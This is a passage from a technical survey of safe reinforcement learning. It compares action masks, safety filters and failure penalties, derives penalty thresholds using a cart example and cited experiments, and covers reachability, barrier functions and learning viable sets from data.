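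Aliasing can do more harm when an algorithm improves its policy by following a slope. In *actor-critic* algorithms, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good the actor's actions are. The algorithm adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Suppose a car's viable throttle settings go up to 0.5, the best setting is 0.3, and the actor proposes 0.9. The filter executes 0.5, as it would for any proposal between 0.5 and 1, so an accurate critic's estimate is flat over that range. The algorithm finds no slope at 0.9 and leaves the actor unchanged, although 0.3 would earn more.

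When actions have several dimensions, projection maps all unsafe proposals along a line perpendicular to the boundary to the same point. The algorithm can still learn to move along the boundary, but not back towards the interior. At a corner of the viable set, projection maps a wedge of proposals to one executed action, which loses even more information.

Markgraf and colleagues compare treating the projection as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. In the first case, the critic estimates the value of proposals and has to learn the flat region from data. Its errors may leave a slope there that happens to help the actor. In the second case, the critic estimates only the value of executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. Changing the proposal perpendicular to the boundary has exactly zero effect on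 the executed action, so the critic's errors cannot give the actor a slope in that direction.

They prove that the best return is the same in both versions, so any difference between them comes from learning. Some algorithms that use random policies and estimate only state values, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), make identical updates in both versions.

Their experiments with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, covered four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and tested it from ten random seeds. They also tried remedies that penalise the distance between the proposed and executed actions, with four different weights. The table shows average test returns, where values closer to zero are better. For the remedies, it shows the best average among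 the settings they tried.

| Task | Projection in the environment | With remedy | Projection in the policy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.52 | −13.23 | −10.52 | −7.47 |
| Quadrotor | −49.43 | −42.81 | −66.34 | −44.34 |
| Navigation | −34.20 | −32.73 | −51.33 | −26.10 |
| Building energy | −16.11 | −18.71 | −26.45 | −12.59 |

Without a remedy, putting the projection into the policy performed clearly worse than the other version in three of the four tasks, and some training runs did not converge. This fits the analysis, since putting the projection into the policy always loses the perpendicular slope. With a remedy, it matched or outperformed the other version.

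The returns varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 in most of the navigation results. The last column also has an advantage because it shows the best of eight settings (two remedies with four weights each), while the other remedy column shows the best of four. Putting the projection into the policy took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Markgraf and colleagues therefore recommend the version with the projection in the environment as a strong starting point, especially when a good penalty weight is hard to choose.

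### Masks, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, where the agent has to hold each system near an equilibrium. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and gave every method the same set of safe states. The protected agents never violated the safety requirement, while the unprotected ones still did occasionally after training had converged.

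On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe proposals with random safe actions gave a higher average reward than projection or masking, and it required fewer interventions than projection. The pendulum task was too easy to show clear differences between the methods. With TD3, for example, replacement, projection and the unprotected agent all ended with average rewards between −0.07 and −0.09.

This does not show that replacement is generally better. The continuous experiments used the centred box as the mask, which can exclude many safe actions, so the masking result may reflect the shape of the box more than masking itself. In both tasks the best state is also safe, which may favour a method that explores the interior of the safe set. Projection could do better in tasks where the best action lies on the boundary.

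In other comparisons, different methods did best. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of automated driving in which masking converged slightly faster than projection, and another in which agents reached the goal less often with masking over discrete actions than with projection over continuous ones. They suspect the discrete version did worse because it had only three actions. For discrete actions, *Excluding the Irrelevant* cites experiments by Huang and colleagues in which masking made training more efficient than penalizing irrelevant actions did, and scaled better with the number of actions.

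With a filter, the engineer must also decide whether the algorithm should learn from the proposed action or the executed one. The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers learning from proposed actions, because these are the actions of the filtered MDP. The executed action describes the transition more directly, but learning from it can work badly with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which are designed for data from the current policy. Krasowski and colleagues tested PPO with projection on the pendulum, using discrete actions. Learning from executed actions gave an average reward of −0.52 and interventions in 28% of steps, compared with −0.15 and 3% for learning from proposed actions.

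### Jitter at the boundary

A filter intervenes only when the system is about to leave the safe set. If the policy keeps pushing the system outwards, the system can repeatedly approach the boundary and retreat from it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection to separate filters, particularly for machines that share control with a person.

For example, suppose a cart learned without a filter. Its best unrestricted plan from (4, 0) is to move at speeds 1, 1, 2 and 3 and go over the edge. If we then add a filter that brakes whenever the cart selects an unsafe action, the cart moves at speeds 1 and 1, and the filter stops it when it tries to speed up in (2, 1). The cart starts again, moves at speeds 1 and 1, and the filter stops it at the edge, for a return of 3.29. A cart that trains with the same filter learns to move at speeds 1, 2, 1 and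 0, for a return of 3.61.

The theorem does not cover the cart whose filter was added after training, because its policy was optimal in the original problem, not in the filtered one. Training with the filter removes any jitter that lowers the reward, since the agent experiences the loss and can learn to move more smoothly. But if the reward does not depend on smoothness, a jittery policy can be optimal, and the theorem does not rule it out. A designer who wants smooth motion has to include smoothness in the reward.

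### Running the policy without its filter

An agent that trains with a filter may never learn to be safe without it. For example, a cart's policy might propose speeding up in every state. If the cart starts from (4, 0), the filter accepts the first two proposals and then makes the cart brake twice. The cart moves at speeds 1, 2, 1 and 0, so this reckless policy is optimal in the filtered problem. Without the filter, the cart goes over the edge in the third step.

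The theorem guarantees safety only if the same filter stays in place, so this example does not contradict it. The filter must therefore work for as long as the machine runs, and so must a mask. In the earlier example with initial estimates of 10, the agent never corrected its estimate for holding in (1, 2). If we remove the mask, holding looks like the best action there, and the cart falls.

Markgraf and colleagues measured how much trained agents still relied on the filter. When TD3 was trained on the quadrotor with the projection in the environment, the filter intervened about 194 times per test episode. Adding a penalty for interventions during training reduced this to 46 in the best-performing setting and raised the return from −49.43 to −42.81. With A2C on the pendulum, a penalty reduced interventions from 170 to fewer than one and raised the return from −177 to about −25.

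In principle, such a penalty does not reduce the best achievable return. An agent can propose the viable actions of an optimal safe policy, so the filter never intervenes and the agent incurs no penalty. For any positive penalty, every optimal policy therefore proposes only viable actions in the states it visits, and it remains safe from the same starting states without the filter. With a penalty of 0.1 per intervention, a policy that always proposes speeding up the cart gets a return of only 2.80, because the penalties continue even after the cart has stopped. A policy that produces the same ride without corrections still gets 3.61.

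The penalty can make learning worse. In the building energy task, TD3 needed no interventions during testing when the penalty weight was 1 or 2, but its return fell from −16.11 to −23.06 and −20.90, respectively. In the navigation task, where the best path runs close to obstacles, the largest weight lowered A2C's return from −19.46 to −56.06 and raised its interventions from 57 to 100 per episode. These results do not show that the filter is safe to remove, because even an agent that needs no interventions in tests may propose an unsafe action in a state the tests did not reach.

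## Replacing the restriction with a penalty for failure

A mask or a filter works only if someone knows which actions are viable. A penalty requires less knowledge. The engineer only has to recognise a failure when it happens, subtract a number p from the agent's reward at that moment, and let an ordinary algorithm maximise the result. If p is large enough, the best policy never leaves the viability kernel, even though nobody has listed the kernel's states. Massiani and colleagues worked out how large it has to be for deterministic systems under a zero-risk constraint. (Under a bounded-risk constraint, as the two-state example showed, a penalty alone does not work.)

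### Penalising the cart

The cart's reward is again its new speed, with a discount factor of 0.9. The cart receives the penalty when it enters the failure set, so a fall in the fourth step carries a discounted penalty of 0.9⁴p, or about 0.656p.

From (4, 0), the best unrestricted plan moves at speeds 1, 1, 2 and 3 and returns 5.71 before the penalty. The best safe plan returns 3.61. A penalty of 3, discounted to 1.97, lowers the unrestricted plan's return to 3.74, so the optimal policy still drives into the unviable state (0, 2). The two plans tie at a penalty of about 3.20, and above that every optimal policy from (4, 0) is safe.

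A cart that starts in (2, 1) needs a slightly larger penalty. It can speed up twice, which earns 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.70 but ends in a fall in the second step, while its best safe plan returns 1.90. The two plans are equally good when the penalty is 2.80/0.81, or about 3.46. The cart from (4, 0) needs a smaller penalty because its best safe plan does not pass through (2, 1), and going there already lowers its return. With a penalty of 3.3, the optimal policy is therefore safe from (4, 0) but not from (2, 1). Checking the other viable states in the same way shows that any penalty above 3.46 is enough for all 16.

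Raising the penalty p further changes nothing in the viable states. An optimally controlled cart starting in one of these states never incurs the penalty, so the values of these states are those of the restricted Bellman equation whether p is 4 or 4,000. Massiani and colleagues call a value function *safe* if every policy optimal for it is both safe and optimal for the constrained problem.

### Why a finite penalty is enough

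The paper's theorem assumes bounded rewards, the existence of optimal policies, and a number T such that the system fails within T steps from any unviable state, whatever the agent does. Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty threshold p* above which the value function is safe.

A deterministic system with finitely many states always meets the assumption, because it fails within k steps from any state that the backward elimination removes in round k. For the cart, the last state removed is (2, 3), in round 2, so T = 2.

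To find p*, take any policy that leaves the kernel at some point. Compare it with a policy that takes the same actions up to that point, then chooses a viable action and stays safe. The two differ only from the exit onwards, so the unsafe policy cannot be optimal if leaving is always worth less than staying:

r_leave + γ × (highest value outside the kernel) < r_stay + γ × V_min.

Here r_leave is the highest reward for any pair outside the viable set, r_stay is the lowest reward for a viable pair, and V_min is the lowest value of any viable state in the restricted problem. The inequality compares the best case for leaving the viable set with the worst case for staying in it, so it covers every other case.

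Outside the kernel, the agent can collect at most the highest reward available there, R, for T + 1 steps, where the last one is for the failed state itself. It pays the penalty after at most T steps, so discounting shrinks the penalty to no less than γᵀp. Therefore

highest value outside the kernel ≤ R (1 + γ + … + γᵀ) − γᵀ p.

(If every reward outside the kernel is negative, R = 0 gives a valid bound.) Substituting this into the inequality and solving for p gives

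p* = [ R (1 + γ + … + γᵀ) + (r_leave − r_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ.

For the cart, R and r_leave are 3, and r_stay and V_min are 0, so the formula gives a penalty of (3 × 2.71 + 3/0.9)/0.81, or about 14.2. This penalty is sufficient, but it is roughly four times the 3.46 that is necessary.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a similar threshold from nearly the same assumption. They charge the agent an amount C at every step after a failure, which adds up to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). If an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, it is enough that

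C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. For the cart, H = 2 and C must exceed 0.70, which corresponds to a single penalty of 7.0. The formula of Massiani and colleagues also gives 7.0 if we leave out the state (2, 3), which the cart cannot enter from a viable state, and the reward for the failed state, which the cart does not receive. The remaining gap between 7.0 and 3.46 arises because both formulas credit the agent with the top reward on its way out and the bottom reward if it stays.

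### Time, discounting and rewards

The division by γᵀ usually matters most. Heavy discounting greatly reduces the weight of a penalty a few steps away, so the penalty has to be much larger. For the cart, the exact threshold is (1 + 2γ)/γ².

| Discount factor | Exact threshold for the cart | Threshold from the general formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.04 | 12.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.46 | 14.2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 45 |
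| 0.1 | 120 | 3,333 |

With γ = 0, no penalty makes the agent safe, because the agent maximises only the next reward and the penalty always comes one step later. An agent restricted to the viable set is safe even with γ = 0.

Less discounting does not always lower the threshold. Massiani and colleagues show this with a continuous-time example of a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, a drive of 5 time units from the ledge. If it drives off the ledge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls and receives the penalty when it hits the ground. Rewards are discounted by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ means a more far-sighted robot. The general formula is exact in this example. If the fall takes 1 unit, the threshold is about 59 for τ = 0.2, 4.4 for τ = 1 and 5.4 for τ = 10. The threshold rises between τ = 1 and τ = 10 because a more far-sighted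 robot gives more weight to the losses during the long drive to safety. If the fall takes 5 units, the threshold for τ = 1 is about 295.

Slow failures therefore require large penalties, and Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earlier of two unviable states when one leads to the other. Suppose the engineer knows that the cart cannot avoid failure from (0, 2), (0, 3) or (1, 3), and ends the run with a penalty as soon as the cart enters one of these states. The threshold then falls from 3.46 to 2.22. This requires knowing some, but not all, of the unviable states. *Viability of Future Actions* generalises the idea to any cost that is zero on viable pairs and positive at some point on every path from the kernel into failure.

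A reward for staying alive has the same effect as a penalty. If failure ends the run and the agent receives an extra b for every step until then, a run that fails at step t collects

b (1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹) = b/(1 − γ) − γᵗ b/(1 − γ).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is a penalty of b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.35 per step therefore makes the cart as safe as a penalty of 3.5.

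Designers often subtract a little reward at every step to make an agent hurry. By the same equation, this raises the penalty needed to deter failure. If the cart loses 1 per step while it is on the table, falling off avoids later losses worth 10, so the threshold for the penalty rises from 3.46 to 13.46.

### A satellite under four reward functions

Massiani and colleagues examined reward design with a simplified satellite, whose state is its distance from the planet and its radial velocity. The task was to hold the satellite at a distance of 10, using a thruster that pushes it inwards or outwards. The satellite fails if it comes too close and crashes, or drifts out of radio range. They computed the value functions numerically on a 401 by 301 grid of states, with one-second time steps and a discount factor of 0.6.

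| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target, 0 elsewhere | Any above 0 |
| 0 everywhere | Any above 0 |
| 1 whenever the distance is within 1 of the target, at any velocity | 111 |
| −1 when the speed is 2 or more, plus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

The last two rewards are typical of *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds intermediate rewards because an agent rarely reaches a single distant target by chance. Both put the highest values in the right place, but they also give the agent an incentive to fail.

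The third reward is positive when the satellite passes through the target zone too fast to recover. With a discount factor of 0.6, a penalty nine steps away is discounted to about 1% of its size, so a reward of 1 now can outweigh a penalty of 99 then. The fourth reward penalises the manoeuvres that would save the satellite, and a crash ends those penalties.

A designer can therefore keep the threshold low by placing positive rewards inside the kernel and negative ones outside it. Massiani and colleagues show that adding such rewards never raises the threshold, although it may change which safe policy is best. The designer rarely knows the kernel exactly, but a rough idea helps. Adding a velocity condition to the third reward, for instance, would exclude most of the states from which the satellite is already lost.

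With the second reward, which includes no task, every viable state has a value of 0 and every unviable state has a negative value, so the sign of the value identifies the kernel. For the satellite, the first reward with a penalty of 1 also separated the two groups, but the gap between them was less than 0.01 because the penalties for the slowest failures arrive so late. An estimate has to be at least that accurate to sort the states correctly.

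*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes a related approach, changing the rewards so that the optimal value indicates whether the result is safe. If that value is at least zero, an optimal stationary policy for the changed rewards is also an optimal safe policy for the original task.

### Random transitions

Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to disturbances using the robust kernel. With finitely many states and actions, a finite penalty threshold also exists for random transitions, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies and each unsafe one has a positive discounted risk of failure. A large enough penalty therefore outweighs the extra return of all these unsafe policies.

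But the threshold can be very large. On the slippery table, a moving cart skids one extra cell with probability q. A cart in (1, 1) that brakes can earn nothing more without risk, while one that holds its speed earns 1 and falls with probability q. Braking is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 1/(0.9q), which is about 11 for q = 0.1 and about 1.1 million for q = 0.000001.

Ruling out every unviable action can require an even larger penalty. If a cart in (4, 1) speeds up, it falls only if it skids twice in a row. When the probability of a skid is one in a million, excluding that action requires a penalty of over 200 billion. Many engineers would accept the resulting one-in-a-trillion risk, and with a smaller penalty the agent will speed up. But the engineer then doesn't set the level of risk directly, because it depends on the penalty, the rewards and the probabilities together.

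Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty for tasks in which some failures are unavoidable. They call a policy safe if its probability of failure is as low as any policy can make it. Their tasks have no discounting and end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. A sufficient penalty is anything above

(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

as long as it also exceeds the largest loss in a single step. D is the longest expected duration of a run under any policy that eventually finishes. C is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of failure, not counting changes that make none. The numerator is the most that an agent could gain by failing, and dividing by C covers the case where taking that gain raises the risk only slightly. For the same reason, the slippery cart needs a larger penalty when skids are rarer.

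### Failing in order to learn

A penalty makes the final policy safe, but an agent without prior knowledge learns about the penalty by incurring it. Of the cart's 60 state-action pairs, 18 send it over the edge immediately, so an agent that tries every pair at least once falls at least 18 times, whereas an agent with a mask would not fall at all.

Thomas and colleagues reduce these failures by letting the agent make its mistakes in a learned model. Their algorithm, SMBPO, trains several neural networks to predict the next state. It simulates sequences of up to ten steps, starting from states the real system has visited, and applies the penalty whenever a sequence ends in failure. The agent can then learn to avoid an action before taking it in reality. Thomas and colleagues prove that the chosen actions are safe if the model's set of predicted next states always contains the true one, the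 agent plans for the worst of these predictions, and some action still looks good enough in that worst case. In practice, SMBPO plans for the average prediction, because planning for the worst made the agent explore too little.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, with five training runs per method: a one-legged hopper, a cheetah that must not land on its head, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Compared with several algorithms that learn without a model, SMBPO achieved similar or better returns with a fraction of the failures, but it did not eliminate them. When they fixed the penalty C by hand, larger values led to fewer failures but slower progress on the task, even though in theory a penalty above the threshold has no drawback.

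Nangue Tasse and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small grid world with a lava cell, where a random action replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They tried penalties from 0 to 5. With small penalties, the agent learned to end runs early by entering the lava, and with large ones it took longer to learn.

They let the agent estimate the penalty instead of choosing it by hand. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has predicted for any state so far, and uses the difference as the penalty. They tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, where a small robot had to reach targets without touching any hazard. The baselines received a fixed penalty of 1 for a collision, and two of them were constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero. Over ten runs, the estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, though the robot also earned less reward.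 A penalty of 1 may have been below the threshold, so the experiment is better evidence about the size of the penalty than about whether penalties work better than constraints. Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on the same tasks in which training with penalties produced policies that satisfied the constraints, and outperformed CPO.

### Large penalties and approximate values

An engineer who can't calculate the threshold might choose an enormous penalty, which an exact table of values can handle but a neural network has trouble with. With a penalty of 1,000, the unviable state (0, 2) is worth 3 − 900 = −897. In (3, 1), the best viable action is worth 2.90 and the next best 2.71. An error of 0.1% of the full range would be about 0.9, nearly five times the difference that the agent has to detect. With a penalty of 4, (0, 2) is worth −0.6 and the problem disappears. Massiani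 and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, as in other areas of numerical optimisation. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalties can make the policy updates noisier and the resulting behaviour overly cautious.

A penalty proportional to the risk of failure can be exact at a finite size, but a smooth one, such as the square of the risk, generally cannot. Suppose the cart chooses once, taking its unsafe plan from (4,0) with probability θ and the safe one otherwise. The unsafe plan adds 2.10θ to the expected return and has a discounted risk of 0.656θ. A penalty of p times the risk rules out the unsafe plan when p is above 3.20. If the penalty is instead p times the square of the risk, a small enough θ adds more to the return than the penalty subtracts, however large p is. Even with p = 100, the best choice is to take the unsafe plan about 2.4% of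 the time.

Neural networks raise a more basic problem. The proof assumes that the penalty can lower values outside the kernel without affecting those inside, but a network uses the same parameters for both, so lowering its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states. This matters most at the edge of the kernel, where two nearly identical states can have very different values. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a network estimates the values.

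### Failures that can take arbitrarily long

The assumption of a longest time to failure conflicts with a standard assumption in continuous-time control. Engineers usually model a machine with *Lipschitz* dynamics, meaning that a small change in the state changes the velocity by at most a proportional amount. Two trajectories that start close together then stay close for a while. A system that starts just outside the kernel therefore moves almost like one that starts on its edge and never fails, and it takes longer to fail the closer it starts to the kernel.

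For example, suppose a vehicle drifts away from the centre of a platform at a speed equal to its distance from the centre, and its motor can push it back at a speed of up to 1. Failure means reaching a distance of 2. At a distance of 1, the motor can exactly cancel the drift. At a distance of 1 + ε, failure is inevitable but can take up to ln(1/ε) units of time, which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001. No single T is long enough for every ε, so the formula for p* does not give a finite number. Massiani and colleagues conclude that such systems need a different condition, which nobody has yet derived.

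Massiani and colleagues argue that the conflict often comes from the model rather than the machine. A common model of walking has states from which a robot takes infinitely many steps to fall. Yet computations for this and similar models show that a walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps, and they report that this matches practice with real robots. They also cite a study of honeybees, which land by extending their legs even though their landing trajectories follow a curve that in theory never reaches the ground. A digital controller on a finite grid, such as the one for the satellite, always has a longest time to failure, but a finer grid may lengthen that time and so require a larger penalty.

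Some continuous-time methods penalize the system for as long as it is outside the permitted region, at a rate that grows with its distance from the region. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind and notes that it permits excursions at any finite weight. A short excursion close to the boundary incurs almost no penalty, so a small reward can outweigh it. A single large penalty for the first violation avoids this problem, but it is harder to handle with methods that rely on smooth functions.

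### Learning with deliberate randomness

Many current algorithms, including the soft actor-critic from the filter experiments, reward the agent for acting unpredictably. They add α × H to the reward at each step, where the *temperature* α is a setting and H is the *entropy* of the policy in the current state:

H = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s).

H is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and ln n if it chooses each of n actions with equal probability. This *entropy regularisation* is popular because it encourages exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* examines how it combines with a penalty for failure, again for deterministic transitions and finitely many states and actions.

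Exact safety is then impossible with any finite penalty. The optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value, including future entropy. This probability is never zero, so the agent has some chance of taking any unviable action available to it.

The article therefore calls a policy *δ-safe* if, in every viable state, each unviable action has a probability of at most δ. It proves that, for any δ above zero, some finite penalty makes the optimal policy δ-safe and as close as desired to the best policy restricted to viable actions. In the proof, the sufficient penalty grows in proportion to the temperature and to ln(1/δ), so a much smaller δ requires only a moderately larger penalty.

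If the values of two actions differ by 5, for example, the agent takes the worse one with a probability of 0.7% at α = 1 and 7.6% at α = 2. At α = 2, the values must differ by 10 to bring the probability back down to 0.7%.

A small δ does not keep a long run safe, because small risks add up over many steps. The solution is to always take the most likely action, called the policy's *mode*, once training is over. With n actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n, so it cannot be unviable if δ is below 1/n. A finite penalty is therefore enough for exact safety, as long as the engineer deploys the mode.

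Entropy also affects which safe route the agent prefers. In a state with k viable actions, a safe policy has entropy of at most ln k. For the cart, this limit is ln 3, or 1.10, in (3, 0), but 0 in (2, 2), where it can only brake. An agent rewarded for entropy therefore avoids states with few viable actions, which tend to lie near the edge of the kernel.

The article illustrates this on a grid with a cliff between the start and the target. At higher temperatures, the most likely path ran farther from the cliff and took longer. The penalty needed to keep the policy safe also rose with the temperature, so under any fixed penalty the policy became unsafe once the temperature was high enough. This happened partly because an agent in the cliff could keep collecting entropy forever. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, this entropy was worth up to 27.7α, which the penalty had to outweigh.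 Ending the run at failure removes this incentive.

Two further experiments used neural networks. A pendulum earned more reward the closer it came to an angle of 40°, which its motor was too weak to hold, and it failed beyond 90°. A one-legged hopper earned reward for moving forward and failed if it fell. Each system had 25 training runs at each temperature, all without noise. The tests used the mode and added random noise to its actions. The table shows the share of test episodes without a failure.

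| Test | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, noise up to half the maximum torque | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, noise up to the maximum torque | 0% | 42% | 66% |
| Hopper, no noise | 93% | 100% | 96% |
| Hopper, noise up to half the maximum torque | 31% | 54% | 95% |

Higher temperatures made both systems much better at withstanding noise that was absent from training. This is an empirical finding, and the article does not prove that more entropy means more tolerance of noise. The proof also does not carry over to neural networks, as the hopper shows. Even without noise, the mode of the hopper's policy failed in 7% of episodes at the lowest temperature, despite a penalty in the hundreds. The added robustness also reduced return. The pendulum stayed more upright, farther from its target angle, and the hopper moved more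 slowly. At high temperatures, some hoppers learned to stand still.

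## Computing the viable set or learning it from data

A mask or a filter, unlike a penalty, needs the viable set or a good approximation of it. An engineer who has a model of the dynamics can compute the set before the agent starts acting. Without a model, a learner has to infer the set from data, and it usually finds out that an action is unsafe by observing a failure.

### Grids and their cost

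Backward elimination needs a finite list of states and actions. For a machine that moves continuously, the engineer divides each variable into steps. With m steps for each of n variables, there are mⁿ states, so each additional variable multiplies the work by m.

Wang and Zhang computed such a grid for a Dubins car, a standard model of a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. They divided each of its two coordinates into 91 steps and its heading into 40, which gives about 331,000 states. Adding a speed with 40 steps would give 13 million states, and adding a second car instead would give 110 billion. A simulated walking robot that appears later in this section has 17 state variables and six action variables. Dividing each variable into ten steps would give 10¹⁷ states and a million actions in every state.

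Massiani, Heim and Trimpe mention a common workaround, in which engineers compute the set for a simplified model with fewer variables and then bound how far the real machine can deviate from that model. They have to keep a safety margin of that size, which excludes some viable pairs.

### Reachability and barrier functions

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* describes the kernel with a function instead of a list. It starts from a *safety margin* g(s), which is negative in failed states and zero or positive elsewhere. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a typical choice. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent keeps that minimum as high as it can:

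V(s) = max over policies of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ) ]

The viability kernel is the set of states with V(s) ≥ 0. If there are disturbances, V is computed as if an opponent chose them to make it as low as possible, and the states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the robust kernel.

For the cart, let g be the distance d while the cart is on the table and −1 once it has fallen. From (2, 2) the cart can brake twice and stop one cell from the edge, so V = 1. From (2, 3) it falls whatever it does, so V = −1, although its current margin is 2.

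The safety value satisfies an equation for a single step,

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

If g takes only the values 0 and −1, solving this equation step by step is the same as the backward elimination. But the equation has more than one solution. For the cart, V = −1 everywhere also satisfies it, which would mean that no state is safe. Applying the equation repeatedly from V = g leads to the right solution, but a learning algorithm usually starts from arbitrary estimates.

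Learning algorithms therefore often use a discounted version, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* traces to work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019. Without disturbances it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

This equation is a contraction, so it has only one solution, but V(s) ≥ 0 now describes the kernel exactly only in the limit as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.9, the unviable state (2, 3) has a value of −0.61, which has the correct sign. With γ = 0.7, its value is 0.11 because the present margin of 2 outweighs a fall two steps away, so the cart would treat the state as safe.

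A *control barrier function* avoids solving for the largest set. It is a function h that is negative in every failed state and for which every state with h(s) ≥ 0 has an action with

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s),

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. (In continuous time, the corresponding condition limits how fast h may fall.) The right-hand side is never negative when h(s) ≥ 0, so an agent that takes only such actions never leaves the region where h ≥ 0. The permitted pairs form a control constraint.

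For the cart, the distance left over after full braking is a barrier function:

h(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2.

Braking leaves h unchanged, so it satisfies the inequality in every state. This proves safety for a table of any length and a cart of any top speed, without listing the states. With α = 1, the permitted actions are exactly the cart's viable ones. A smaller α makes the cart approach the edge more slowly. With α = 0.5, a cart that starts at (4, 0) cannot exceed speed 1 and has to stop one cell before the edge, so its best return drops from 3.61 to 2.71.

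Barrier functions suit filters because the inequality often depends on the action in a simple way. In many machines, the rate of change of the state is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the action and a part proportional to the action, such as a motor's torque. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* notes that in each state of these *control-affine* systems, a flat boundary separates the viable actions from the others. A filter then has to project the proposed action onto the viable side of this boundary, which is quick to compute.

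Finding h is difficult. For the cart, we knew the stopping distance, but there is no general recipe for a complicated machine, and a poorly chosen h may certify only a small part of the viable set. A safety value V computed on a grid can serve as h, since the best action in a viable state never lowers V, but this again requires the grid computation. Both methods do keep the agent safe from the first step of learning onward, as long as the model is accurate.

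### Marking unsafe pairs with minus infinity

Without a model, a learner can carry out the elimination from experience. Castellano and colleagues do this with the barrier function introduced earlier, which is 0 for safe pairs and −∞ for unsafe ones, and is unrelated to control barrier functions. With the damage signal D, it satisfies

B(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′) ].

As in the backward elimination, a pair is therefore unsafe if it can cause damage or lead to a state with no safe actions. The learner starts with B = 0 everywhere. After each transition, it updates its estimate for the pair it just tried by adding log(1 − D) and the best value in the next state.

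Suppose a learner can place the cart in any state and try one action at a time. The cart falls once for each of the 18 pairs that lead straight over the edge, and the learner marks each of these pairs with −∞. It can mark the other nine unsafe pairs without any more falls. For example, once it has marked all three actions in (0, 2), it can mark speeding up in (2, 1) when it sees that this action takes the cart to (0, 2).

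The learner never marks a viable pair by mistake. Its list of allowed pairs therefore contains the whole viable set throughout, plus the unsafe pairs that it has not yet found. Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples until none are left is at most

(L + 1) × (N/ρ) × ln(N + 1).

N is the number of state-action pairs, ρ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and L is the longest time an unsafe action may take to cause damage. For the dry table, with N = 60, ρ = 1 and L = 2, the bound is about 740. If skids have a probability of one in a million, the bound is about 740 million, because the learner can't learn from a skid until one happens.

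They compare this with finding a policy within ε of the best return, which takes a number of samples proportional to 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). Whether safety is easier to learn, as they argue, depends on ρ. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the factor for the return is 100,000. The factor for safety, (L + 1)/ρ, is 3 for the dry table but 3 million for the rare skid, so rare dangers can be harder to find than good policies.

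An agent can learn the barrier function alongside an ordinary value function and add the two. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) tested this in *Assured RL*, using a small maze where touching a wall was unsafe. They trained 1,000 agents with a barrier function and 1,000 with standard Q-learning, which received a reward of −∞ for hitting a wall. Both groups learned the route at about the same speed. The agents with the barrier eventually stopped hitting walls. The others kept hitting them because they still took a random action in a tenth of their steps, and these could include actions they had already learned were harmful.

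The later article tested whether a learned barrier helps with a new task. A simulated robot first spent two million episodes learning which moves in a square room lead to collisions with the walls or an obstacle. It then learned to drive to a target. With the barrier, it reached the target in all 100 test runs at every stage of training. A standard agent reached it in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000. Learning the barrier took 40 times as many episodes as the longer training period, so it is worthwhile only if the robot has many tasks to learn or if safety matters for its own sake.

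### A measure of how much choice is left

The barrier function jumps from 0 to −∞ at the edge of the viable set, so a learner gets no warning as it approaches. The safety measure of Heim and colleagues changes gradually. They define Λ(s) as the quantity of viable actions in state s. For discrete actions this is their number, and for continuous ones it is the length, area or volume that they fill. The measure of a pair is the quantity of viable actions in the state it leads to:

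Λ_Q(s, a) = Λ(s′).

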